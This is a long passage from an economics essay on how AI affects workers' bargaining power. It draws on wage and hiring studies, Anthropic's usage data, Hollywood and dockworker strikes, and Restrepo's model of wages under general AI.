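Anyone who still remembers the manual method may be in a very strong bargaining position. Suppose the software fails, the firm loses $1,000 for each day its books are late, and a newcomer would need 30 days to learn the method. An accountant who already knows it can save the firm up to $30,000 and can ask for a good part of that. If three of her colleagues know it too, the firm can choose whoever asks for the least. She also loses her advantage once the firm trains someone else or repairs the software.

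Old computer systems create this kind of scarcity. Many banks and government agencies still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that few young programmers learn. When unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's systems in April 2020, the governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, which shows that even a desperate employer doesn't always offer more money. AI can now read and rewrite much old code, which may end the specialists' advantage.

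Employers can prevent some of the loss by paying people to practice. The US aviation regulator advised airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, and *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. Airlines and hospitals have a strong reason to do this because people can die when the technology fails. An employer has much less reason to pay for practice that mainly helps its staff get jobs elsewhere.

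### From a test score to a wage

None of these studies measured whether people with weaker unaided skills earned less or lost bargaining power. A lower score would reduce someone's pay only if employers valued unaided work and could tell who was bad at it. Even then, if every endoscopist in Poland lost the same amount of unaided skill, a hospital that lost one would find it no easier to hire a replacement.

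A better study could introduce AI at randomly chosen clinics, test all the doctors without it every year, and track their pay and job offers. If atrophy weakens their outside options, the doctors whose unaided skill fell should get worse offers from clinics that don't use the software. They should also get smaller raises, but mainly in places where those clinics are the obvious alternative employers. Unexpected software failures would provide a second test, much as unexpected deaths did in the German study of small firms. If the people who could still work unaided got raises or better offers afterwards, that would be good evidence that rare skills give workers leverage.

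Researchers don't yet have the data for this. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the large datasets on how people use AI don't record what they learn, and the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. A study of pay would also have to run for years, and the clinics would probably replace the software before the study ended.

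## What AI has done so far to the leverage of cognitive workers

AI tools have both helped and competed with people who work mainly with information since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few of these workers seem to have lost their jobs to AI so far. But there are signs that they get fewer good offers from other employers, which weakens their bargaining position even if they keep their jobs. Companies also seem to be hiring fewer beginners.

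### Which tasks AI takes

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, calculated how jobs would change if they lost the tasks that people already use Claude for (Anthropic, 2026). It used a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. The database doesn't list the schooling each task requires, so Anthropic trained a model to predict it from the task's description. For example, legal secretaries typically need 12 years of schooling, but the model predicted 17.7 years for one of their tasks, searching for relevant laws and court decisions, because the task resembles lawyers' work.

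By this measure, the tasks that appeared in Claude conversations required 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks in the American economy. Removing them would therefore leave less-skilled work in most occupations. Suppose a travel agent's job consisted of four equally important tasks: planning tours (13.5 years), working out what they cost (13.4), printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payment (11.5). The average is 12.6 years. Claude covers the first two, and without them the average drops to 11.75.

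In some other jobs, AI can do the easier tasks but not the harder ones. Claude can keep a property manager's sales records and compare rents with the market, but the manager would still have to secure loans and negotiate with architects.

This result is a calculation about hypothetical jobs, and Anthropic did not observe any real job becoming less skilled. The calculation assumes that workers stop doing a task once people use Claude for it, but in 52 percent of the conversations people were learning something or working on the task with Claude. Claude also failed at about a third of college-level tasks. A technical writer who has to check Claude's analysis of a new field still needs to understand the field, and a teacher who uses Claude to prepare a lecture still has to give it.

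Schooling is also a poor measure of expertise. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker requires little formal education, but Autor and Thompson would count it as expert work. And in their model, pay depends on the hardest remaining task, which may not change when the average difficulty falls. Anthropic suggests that their theory might predict lower pay and more jobs for travel agents, but only if years of schooling are an adequate measure of expertise.

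Later data suggest that people have started using Claude for slightly simpler things. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the schooling needed to understand a typical request had fallen from 12.2 to 11.9 years in three months. But this was partly because more people were asking about sports and the weather and programmers were moving to other Anthropic products, so the drop is probably weak evidence about jobs.

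In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for Anthropic's June report (Anthropic, 2026), 57 percent thought AI had made their skills more valuable. However, about 30 percent of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and the survey left out people who rarely used Claude.

### Lower starting pay and fewer job changes

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides the evidence that bears most directly on bargaining power. It covers American industries that depend on knowledge work, such as finance, information and professional services. Its data on pay and employment across whole occupations come from a government survey that runs to 2025. Its data on job ads, starting pay and job changes run to June 2026 and come from Revelio, a company that collects online résumés and professional profiles.

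The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up, then compared more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. The Revelio data let them compare occupations within the same firm. Suppose a company employs copywriters, who are highly exposed, and event staff, who are not. If the company cuts starting pay equally for both in a bad year, the comparison shows no effect. An effect appears only if copywriters' starting pay falls relative to that of event staff.

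The table compares an occupation near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) with one near the bottom (the 10th):

| Outcome | Estimated effect of high exposure |
|---|---|
| Median pay of all workers, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job ads, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Number of jobs, 2023–2025 | No clear change |
| Workers who leave their employer each year | −3.0 percentage points |
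| Workers who move straight to another job | −2.8 percentage points |
| Workers who leave and don't start another job within 90 days | No clear change |

Moves to another job fell by more than a quarter from their usual rate, which is a large drop. Pay fell too, so people probably weren't staying because they were happier in their jobs. Azar and colleagues conclude that workers' outside options got worse before their jobs disappeared. In the simple wage bargain, this is a fall in *b*, which lowers the wage even if the employer doesn't intend to automate the job. The finding also fits the earlier suggestion that employed people bargain with the next job offer in mind.

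The three economists also tested how strongly workers respond to pay. If workers can easily go elsewhere, a firm that pays badly will lose a lot of them. In the most exposed fifth of their sample, 1 percent higher pay went with about 5.2 percent fewer departures before ChatGPT, but only 2.9 percent fewer afterwards. A standard formula turns this into a rough measure of employers' power over wages:

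**gap between what a worker adds and the wage = 1 / (2 × responsiveness)**

The gap rises from 1 / (2 × 5.16), or about 10 percent of the wage, to 1 / (2 × 2.95), or about 17 percent. Azar and colleagues present this only as an illustration, since the formula leaves out individual bargaining and other factors. Even after the drop, the most exposed workers responded more to pay than the least exposed had before ChatGPT. So the most exposed workers may have lost an unusually strong position, but their position now may not be unusually weak.

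By 2026, high exposure to AI had lowered starting pay by about 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, with no clear effect in senior ones. Rank seems to matter more than age, because junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as younger ones. Departures fell at every level, so even senior workers may be getting fewer job offers.

People who listed AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than similar colleagues. But starting pay fell in the jobs where those skills became more common. Learning to use AI may help a worker earn more than colleagues without protecting the occupation's pay.

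### How far to trust the wage estimates

The direction of the wage effect is more certain than its size. Azar and colleagues gave extra weight to some occupations to make the more and less exposed groups comparable. Without this adjustment, the average wage fall in the government data is a little over 1 percent instead of 4.6 percent. In the Revelio data, counting every group of workers equally, whatever its size, cuts the estimate by more than half.

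Revelio also estimates much of its starting pay data from job titles and other details, although the pay listed in job ads fell too. The overall drop of 10.8 percent is larger than the drop at any of the three levels of seniority. The samples differ, but part of the overall drop may come from a change in the mix of positions that companies were filling.

Departures from exposed jobs began to fall in 2023, when few companies had reorganized around AI, so the timing also raises some doubt about whether AI caused the decline. Workers may have become more cautious about moving, or employers may have stopped hiring in the hope of automating later. But something unrelated to AI could also have slowed the market for office workers that year.

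The estimates can't show whether employers gained power over wages or needed less of this work. The effect on a copywriter who wants a raise is much the same either way, because they have fewer good job offers to cite.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported in 2025 that chatbots had not changed earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Chatbot users said they saved about 3 percent of their time, but only a small part of this gain showed up in their pay. That fits the low worker's share, about a tenth, that Jäger and colleagues suggest. However, the data ended in 2024, before AI could do long tasks on its own, and collective agreements cover most Danish workers, which may keep pay from rising or falling quickly.

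### Fewer jobs for beginners

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied employment using records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths, while it rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers in the same occupations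 had no comparable shortfall.

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell because companies hired fewer of them, not because they left more often. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

Other evidence also suggests that AI has affected hiring more than existing jobs. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but some signs of slower hiring of young people. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while ten said they were hiring more.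 Only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to search its databases themselves.

These companies were customers of an AI company, and the researchers chose them for variety, so the shares don't apply to the whole economy. Layoffs may also be easier to miss when the workers aren't on the payroll. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that many of the companies had cut back on contractors, particularly abroad.

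Anthropic hires a smaller share of junior technical staff than it used to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. When hiring, managers now look more for judgment and independence and less for technical knowledge. This suggests that, at least for now, the scarce workers are those who can decide what to check.

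A company that hires less meets little resistance. As Neely points out, it doesn't have to announce anything. The people it would have hired don't know who they are, and they can't strike because they don't work there. The existing staff keep their jobs, so they have less reason to fight than the New York printers did, although their numbers shrink as people leave, as the printers' did.

In theory this could strengthen experienced workers, as with the older teamsters, and experienced workers' employment has held up in the payroll data. But if they had gained much leverage, they should be getting better offers and changing jobs more often, and Azar and colleagues found them changing jobs less.

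The two American studies had different findings on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies had adjusted employment, with no comparable change in base pay. They studied full-time workers already on the payroll, while the largest pay cuts in the other study were in new positions. A company reluctant to cut its employees' pay may offer newcomers less or hire fewer of them. That can't fully explain the difference, because the government survey that showed lower pay also covers existing workers.

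### Interest rates, remote work and overhiring

Other things besides AI changed after 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. And occupations that AI can help with can often be done from home, where beginners may be harder to train.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. They compared employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records going back to 2018:

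| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, which kept widening long after they had peaked. Adjusting for education halves the gap, perhaps because something other than AI has hurt young graduates. But AI is good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect.

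Overhiring is harder to rule out. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic. By November 2022, however, exposed occupations had roughly regained their earlier position relative to the others, so the later fall took them below it. The pattern also holds without technology firms or computer occupations, where one would most expect a correction of overhiring.

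A general hiring slowdown could explain why only the young were affected, because a 23-year-old needs to be hired, while a 45-year-old usually just needs to keep a job. American companies have been both hiring and firing less since 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the slowdown doesn't fully explain the gap between younger and older workers, partly because they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. They still call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

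Azar and colleagues control for anything that affected a whole company equally, including its borrowing costs. Their strictest tests also control for anything that affected a particular occupation within a company or a city, and starting pay still fell. But these tests rely on small differences between specialties within the same occupation, so they are less informative about office work in general.

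AI probably explains some of the weaker hiring of young people, but the evidence can't show how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite California research that found some signs of increased layoffs among exposed graduates, which would mean that employers are not adjusting through reduced hiring alone.

### Customer support

Customer support shows how AI could weaken experienced workers' leverage without replacing them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a software company's customers. The company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. It had learned from past conversations, especially the best agents', which replies worked.

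Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved by around 30 percent, while the best got slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement, so they had apparently learned from it, unlike the programmers who did worse on a quiz after using AI.

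The company also became less dependent on its veterans. Suppose a veteran resolves 30 problems a day and a new agent starts at 20, then catches up steadily over six months (about 120 working days). If the veteran quits and the new agent takes over, the company resolves an average of 5 fewer problems a day during that time, or 600 fewer in total. With the assistant, the new agent starts at 26 and catches up in two months (about 40 working days), so the company resolves an average of 2 fewer a day, or 80 fewer in total. The veteran is as good as ever but has less leverage when threatening to quit.

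The assistant achieved this partly by spreading what the best agents knew, as Taylor wanted managers to do. The veterans got no extra pay for teaching their replacements this way.

The study didn't measure wages, so the loss of leverage is an inference. The assistant made new agents more productive, which could even have raised their pay, and fewer of them quit. If pay for experience did shrink, long-serving workers in junior positions would probably lose the most. Azar and colleagues estimated the largest pay losses among junior workers over 40, which would fit, but they couldn't identify the reason.

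Companies hire fewer beginners even though AI helps beginners most. If the number of customer questions stays the same, a company whose new agents work 30 percent faster needs fewer agents, and the easiest way to reduce their number is to stop hiring. AI can also answer by itself the simple questions that beginners used to start with. Anthropic notes that companies already use Claude in automated systems that handle customers' payment and billing problems. AI can help a new agent compete with a veteran only while the company still wants a person to answer.

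### Strikes over AI and automation

A few groups of workers have stopped their employers from using technology as they liked. They did so by striking together, before the technology could replace them:

| Workers | Strike | Main terms on technology |
|---|---|---|
| American film and television writers | 148 days, 2023 | AI can't count as a writer, and studios can't make writers use it |
| American film and television actors | 118 days, 2023 | Consent and pay for digital replicas |
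| American video game performers | Nearly 11 months, 2024–2025 | Consent for replicas, which performers can suspend during a strike |
| Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts | 3 days, 2024 | No fully automated terminals, and job guarantees when employers add new equipment |

The writers' 2023 contract was meant to stop studios from dividing up work to lower pay, a method Babbage described. Without it, a studio could have had AI write a first draft and then paid a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Under the contract, AI output doesn't count as a script or as source material, so a writer who starts from it gets the same pay and credit as one who starts from nothing. A studio has to tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

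The contract protected the terms of the work better than the amount of it. According to the Writers Guild, the number of television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, which included part of the strike. Streaming companies were cutting back on new shows at the time, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Barnett found that unions facing earlier machines also protected the terms of work better than the amount.

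Actors faced the possibility that a studio could scan them once and use the scan forever. Under their 2023 contract, a studio needs an actor's consent to make a replica. If it uses the replica in place of the actor on a production that employs them, it pays for the days the actor would have worked. This removes much of the saving from using a replica, as the New York printers' deal did for outside tape. Actors got less protection against wholly artificial performers, which don't resemble anyone specific. Studios have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but they don't need its permission.

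The video game performers went further in 2025. If they strike, they can suspend their consent for companies to generate new material from their replicas. Without this clause, a company could keep making a game with the voices of striking performers. In the simple wage bargain, the clause weakens the employer's fallback during a dispute, which makes it more valuable than a right to be notified.

Hollywood's animators did less well. They settled without a strike in late 2024 and won rights to notice and consultation, but no general right to refuse to work with AI. Studios can send much of the animators' work abroad, so the animators had less leverage.

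### Automation at the ports

The dockworkers had the shortest strike and got some of the strongest terms. In 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off talks after it found that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks. In October tens of thousands of its members shut down ports from Maine to Texas. They went back to work after three days, when the employers offered to raise the top basic hourly rate by about 62 percent over six years, from $39 to $63. The two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025.

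The contract, which lasts until September 2030, allows new technology. Employers can use partly automated cranes if they meet agreed staffing levels, but they can't build terminals that run without dockworkers.

The West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, accepted machinery in 1960 in return for guaranteed earnings and early retirement. Since 2008 their contract has let employers automate terminals, and several terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach now use driverless vehicles or automated cranes to move containers.

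Automation's effect on jobs is disputed. A union-funded study in 2022 estimated that automation had eliminated more than 500 full-time jobs a year at the two ports. An employer-funded study found that working hours had grown about twice as fast at automated terminals as at others. Both could be right if automated terminals took business from neighboring terminals. In either case, the West Coast dockworkers kept their leverage. Their 2023 contract, which followed disruptions at several ports, raised pay by 32 percent over six years.

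### Why most office workers can't do the same

The writers and the dockworkers won because nearly everyone who does their work belongs to their union, and because employers couldn't easily get the work done elsewhere. A container ship can go to another port, but not if the same union has closed every port on the coast. Neither group's win depended on the work being impossible to automate, and ports in China and the Netherlands already run with far fewer dockworkers.

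The law helped Hollywood's writers and actors. American copyright law doesn't protect material that has no human author, so a studio that relied on AI for its scripts would risk losing control of its films. Many states also give people rights over their likeness. Audiences want to see particular actors, so those actors are hard to replace however good the software gets. Even so, the writers had to go nearly five months without pay, because studios had finished shows and old films to sell in the meantime.

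Most office workers have none of these protections. Only about 1 or 2 percent of workers in American finance and in professional and technical services belong to unions. Their employers can often move the work to another office, another country or a contractor, or delay it for a week. If the accountants at one firm walked out, its clients could go to a rival. To work, a strike over AI would have to cover most of an industry, as the writers' strike did, and office workers rarely have an organization that could call one.

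Cognitive workers also disagree more about whether AI is a threat. In Anthropic's interviews with its users, people in the most exposed quarter of occupations worried about losing their jobs three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. In its June survey, people feared more for junior colleagues than for themselves. More than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60 percent, while only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own. Most union members would therefore have to give up pay to protect somebody else's job, as in Parker's account of industrial unions.

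Office workers with a union can sometimes enforce limits on AI. Journalists at the American news organization *Politico* had a contract that required 60 days' notice before the company introduced AI that would significantly affect their work. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that *Politico* had broken the contract by publishing AI-generated summaries and reports without the required notice or enough human oversight. The ruling gave the journalists a chance to bargain over those tools, but it didn't give them a veto.

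## From one trade to the whole economy

Few office workers belong to an organization that could call a strike over AI, so most of them depend on having somewhere else to go. Workers who lost a trade to an earlier machine usually did have somewhere to go, because most other work went on as before. People who predict that AI will take away most people's economic leverage therefore need an argument for why the past is a poor guide. It goes roughly like this:

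1. Workers who lost one trade to a machine could look for work in another.
2. New kinds of work appeared, and they needed people.
3. Some essential tasks still needed people, and machines made those tasks more valuable.
4. Machines were expensive, or could do only one thing.
5. AI that could do cognitive work in general would remove all four protections at about the same time.

The claims about the past are mostly right, although these protections helped some workers much more than others. The claim about AI is less certain.

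### Famous defeats and quiet adjustments

How well workers seem to have done in the past depends partly on which trades historians write about. Suppose machines changed 100 trades, and pay collapsed in 10 of them. If historians wrote about eight of those 10 but only four of the other 90, a reader of all 12 histories would think that pay collapses two-thirds of the time. Historians have written much more about the handloom weavers than about accounting clerks, whose pay rose after computers took over their easier tasks.

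Studies of many occupations are less prone to this problem, and they show milder effects. Autor and Thompson found that routine automation lowered employment but often raised wages in the occupations it affected. However, an occupation's average wage covers only the people who still work in it, so it leaves out a clerk who lost her job and now earns less in a shop.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Unions keep minutes and contracts, and newspapers report strikes, so organized trades are easier to study than unorganized ones. The mule spinners and the New York printers had unusually strong unions, and workers who left no records might have fared much worse. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

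Even a perfectly representative sample of trades wouldn't settle the question about AI, because every trade in it would have had a working economy around it.

### When AI threatens every trade at once

An office worker's alternative to her present job is usually another office job. If AI threatens only her trade, that alternative is as good as before. If it threatens every office trade, other employers gain the same leverage over their staff, and the jobs open to her pay less.

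In the simple wage bargain, her output was worth 100, her employer's fallback was 20, and she could get 40 elsewhere, which gave her a wage of 60. Suppose the 40 was an average, based on an even chance of another office job at 60 or a manual job at 20. Then an AI system that can do her work for 65 comes on the market, raising her employer's fallback to 35.

| Situation | What she could get elsewhere | Her wage |
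|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 60 |
| AI threatens only her trade | 40 | 52.5 |
| AI threatens every office trade | 35 | 50 |
| Manual pay also falls to 10 | 28.3 | 46.7 |
| Her chance of another office job also falls to one in ten | 12.9 | 38.9 |

In each of the last four situations, her employer could buy the same AI system at the same price but never does, so her wage keeps falling only because her alternatives get worse. The gap between the effect of worse alternatives and the effect of the threat to her own trade is wider if workers get a tenth of the surplus rather than half. The threat would then lower her wage by 1.5, while a drop from 40 to 20 in what she could get elsewhere would lower it by 18.

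Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American pay suggests that workers hit by earlier automation passed much of the damage on to other workers by competing for their jobs. If every group lost its work at once, the damage could not be spread this way.

AI probably wouldn't affect every group of workers at once, since manual work may be harder to automate than office work. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI competes more closely with cognitive workers than with manual ones. As AI spreads, cognitive pay falls relative to manual pay, until cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. In this model, the optimal policy is to subsidize AI before that point and tax it afterward. The model is purely theoretical and doesn't predict when that point will come.

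Manual work would offer displaced office workers only limited protection. An accountant can start cleaning offices next week, but so can every other accountant, and the competition would push down cleaners' pay. Becoming an electrician takes years, so electricians would keep their bargaining power for longer, but the trade wouldn't help an accountant who needs a job now.

### New kinds of work

Two centuries of automation haven't made workers unnecessary, and the clearest reason is that people kept finding new kinds of work to do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, consider new expert tasks by far the largest counterweight to automation. Nineteenth-century British wages eventually recovered as railways, new industries and offices created jobs that hadn't existed. In the United States, workers' share of income rose during the first eight decades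 of the twentieth century, though it has fallen since.

Many Americans work in kinds of jobs that are fairly new. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of research by David Autor and three colleagues, reports that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had an occupational specialty that didn't exist in 1940. Data science, for example, became a separate occupation in US statistics only in 2018. By 2024 it employed 246,000 people at a median of $113,000 a year.

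People in new work earn more than similar people in older jobs, which suggests that they have skills few others have yet. This wage premium shrinks as more people learn those skills. It is four times as large for new work that comes from technology as for other new work, such as conference planning, and it lasts longer.

But new work often goes to different people from those who lost the old. Workers under 30 are the most likely to do it, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. In 1950 much of it was in factories and offices, where someone without a degree could get a decent job. Recently most of it has been in professional and managerial jobs. New work for people without degrees has been mainly in health and personal services, which tend to pay less.

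New work has also stopped keeping up with automation. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a study in which new tasks fully offset the tasks that machines took over between 1947 and 1987. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) found from industry data that displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed over the three decades before 2019. So new tasks were already protecting workers less before ChatGPT.

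Speed may be a bigger problem. If 18 percent of workers have types of jobs introduced since 1970, new work has grown by roughly 0.4 percentage points of employment a year. If AI automated a fifth of all work in five years, new work at that pace would replace about a tenth of what was lost. New work might grow faster when technology changes faster, and governments can encourage it. American counties where the government built large factories during the Second World War had more new work in 1950 than similar counties elsewhere, but the difference was only 0.35 percentage points of employment.

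The new work might also not go to people. When electricians began installing computer networks, no machine could do the work, because an engineer would have had to design one for it. AI that can learn most cognitive tasks might learn a new one before many people had trained for it. New work pays a premium while few can do it, and AI could make that period very short. The history of new work is good evidence that people keep wanting new things, but weaker evidence that they will keep needing other people to provide them.

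### AI that makes expertise more valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI could create expert work as well as destroy it. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives instructions detailed enough for untrained people to do the job, so airlines stop paying for training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also helps novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet. Only the third is clearly good for mechanics in general, because it gives them new expertise without making existing expertise less scarce.

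They are optimistic mainly because a tool has to be nearly flawless to replace people, but not to help an expert. A stethoscope is useful even though it can't diagnose anyone. Since AI makes mistakes, they expect it to work better in many jobs as a collaborator than as a replacement.

That argument gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes. It also assumes that employers want the collaborator. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that leading companies expect to earn more from automating expertise than from extending it, which is why they want governments to change the incentives. One of their real examples is a Schneider Electric tool that helps engineers and electricians troubleshoot equipment. It reportedly halved the time engineers needed for maintenance reports, but there are no data on how it affected their pay.

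They also accept that labor would lose its scarcity value altogether if a tool let anyone do anything without training. So their disagreement with people who expect a general loss of bargaining power is mostly about which kind of AI companies will build.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with general AI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to pay if AI could do everything. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to turn computing capacity, or compute, into any work that people do, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. Compute keeps growing but is always limited, so it may not be worth using on every task.

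The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, which means that the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of this work also grows without limit or the work becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work is everything the economy can keep growing without, such as hospitality, literature and customer support. (He suspects that academic economics belongs here too.)

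Suppose that only people moved goods and that computers did everything else. Compute would keep growing while the number of people stayed the same, so transport would limit the rest of the economy and get more and more expensive. Eventually it would be profitable to use some compute for transport. By this reasoning, computers end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them.

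From then on, workers are worth the compute they save. In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work,

**output = A × (compute + human compute)**

Here *A* is the value of what one unit of compute produces. Human compute is the amount of compute it would take to replace all the workers, with each worker doing the task that requires the most compute. A worker's wage is *A* times the compute needed to replace that worker.

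For example, imagine 100 workers who earned $40 each before AI. Replacing one of them takes 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $5, so the wage in the AGI economy is $50.

| Compute | Wage | Total wages | Income from compute | Labor share | Output lost if all workers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AI) | $40 | $4,000 | $0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 units | $50 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% | 50% |
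| 9,000 units | $50 | $5,000 | $45,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 99,000 units | $50 | $5,000 | $495,000 | 1% | 1% |

(The labor share starts at 100 percent because the model contains nothing but labor and compute.)

These workers are better off than before AI, and their pay never falls again. But their share of income shrinks toward zero, and so does the damage they could do by refusing to work. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Workers therefore lose the leverage they would have if they all acted together, which protected the spinners and the dockworkers. Individually, they had no bargaining power to lose, because the model's markets are perfectly competitive.

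### Would wages really rise?

Restrepo argues that total wages must end up at least as high as before AGI. A small group that includes workers of every kind could live in a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn less than that in the AGI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already allocate workers efficiently.

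In effect, the zone is an outside option for workers as a group. It only works if they can get what they need to live there. If data centers outbid them for land and energy, they can't go back to the old economy, and the guarantee fails. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks AGI would also expand the supply of such resources. He adds that the total of wages and land income would still rise, which is less reassuring for workers who own no land.

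The guarantee also covers only total pay, so an accountant's pay could fall by half if enough other people's pay rose. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which computers do no work. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that it isn't clear whether workers would gain from moving from here to full automation. They also doubt that workers would keep getting what their work is worth if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

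People could suffer during the transition even if wages ended up higher. Suppose a translator can also edit and teach. When AI can translate, she moves to editing, and when it can edit, she moves to teaching. Her pay stays high as long as AI can't do her last remaining task. Once AI can teach too, her pay drops to the cost of the compute that would replace her. In Restrepo's model, this drop is sudden if better algorithms make the automation possible, but pay changes gradually if the main obstacle is a shortage of compute.

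### Tasks that still need people

Machines often make the remaining human tasks more valuable, as spinning machines did for handloom weaving. But the weavers' golden age ended partly because so many people learned to weave. So an essential human task gives workers bargaining power only while few people can do it and no machine can. In Restrepo's model, workers whose tasks AI can't do yet may earn large premiums, but only temporarily.

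Jobs that stay human forever don't help workers much in his model either. People may keep working as hotel receptionists, but only while they cost less than the compute needed to replace them, so their pay has a ceiling that doesn't rise as the economy grows.

This conclusion depends on whether enough compute can substitute for a person. Restrepo thinks it can, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that worked like the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired. Thompson and colleagues reply that some work is valuable because a human does it. Computers couldn't replace athletes, for example, because human struggle and achievement are the point of sport.

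The labor share would not vanish if people spent a steady part of their growing income on work that had to be done by humans. In the example with 99,000 units of compute, if people spent 5 percent of the $500,000 total income this way, the 100 workers would share $25,000, or $250 each, which is five times what the model predicts. Thompson and colleagues note that people shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, a shift that Restrepo's assumptions rule out. But audiences may care only about a few star athletes, so much of the money could go to very few people.

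Restrepo seems more likely to be right about medical diagnosis, where patients mainly want the correct answer, than about sport or live music. Nobody knows what fraction of spending in a much richer economy would go to work like sport and live music, and labor's long-run share of income depends heavily on that fraction.

### What it costs to replace a person

Employers often kept workers because a machine cost too much or did too little. A Linotype could set type but couldn't keep accounts. A general AI system could do many kinds of work, so an employer could threaten to replace workers in many occupations with the same system.

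The cost of automation could protect workers for longer. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But that estimate could be too reassuring, because a general system might avoid much of the expense of tailoring AI to each employer.

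Progress in hardware has slowed. By one measure, computer chips' performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms have more than made up for the slowdown. According to Thompson and colleagues, they improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

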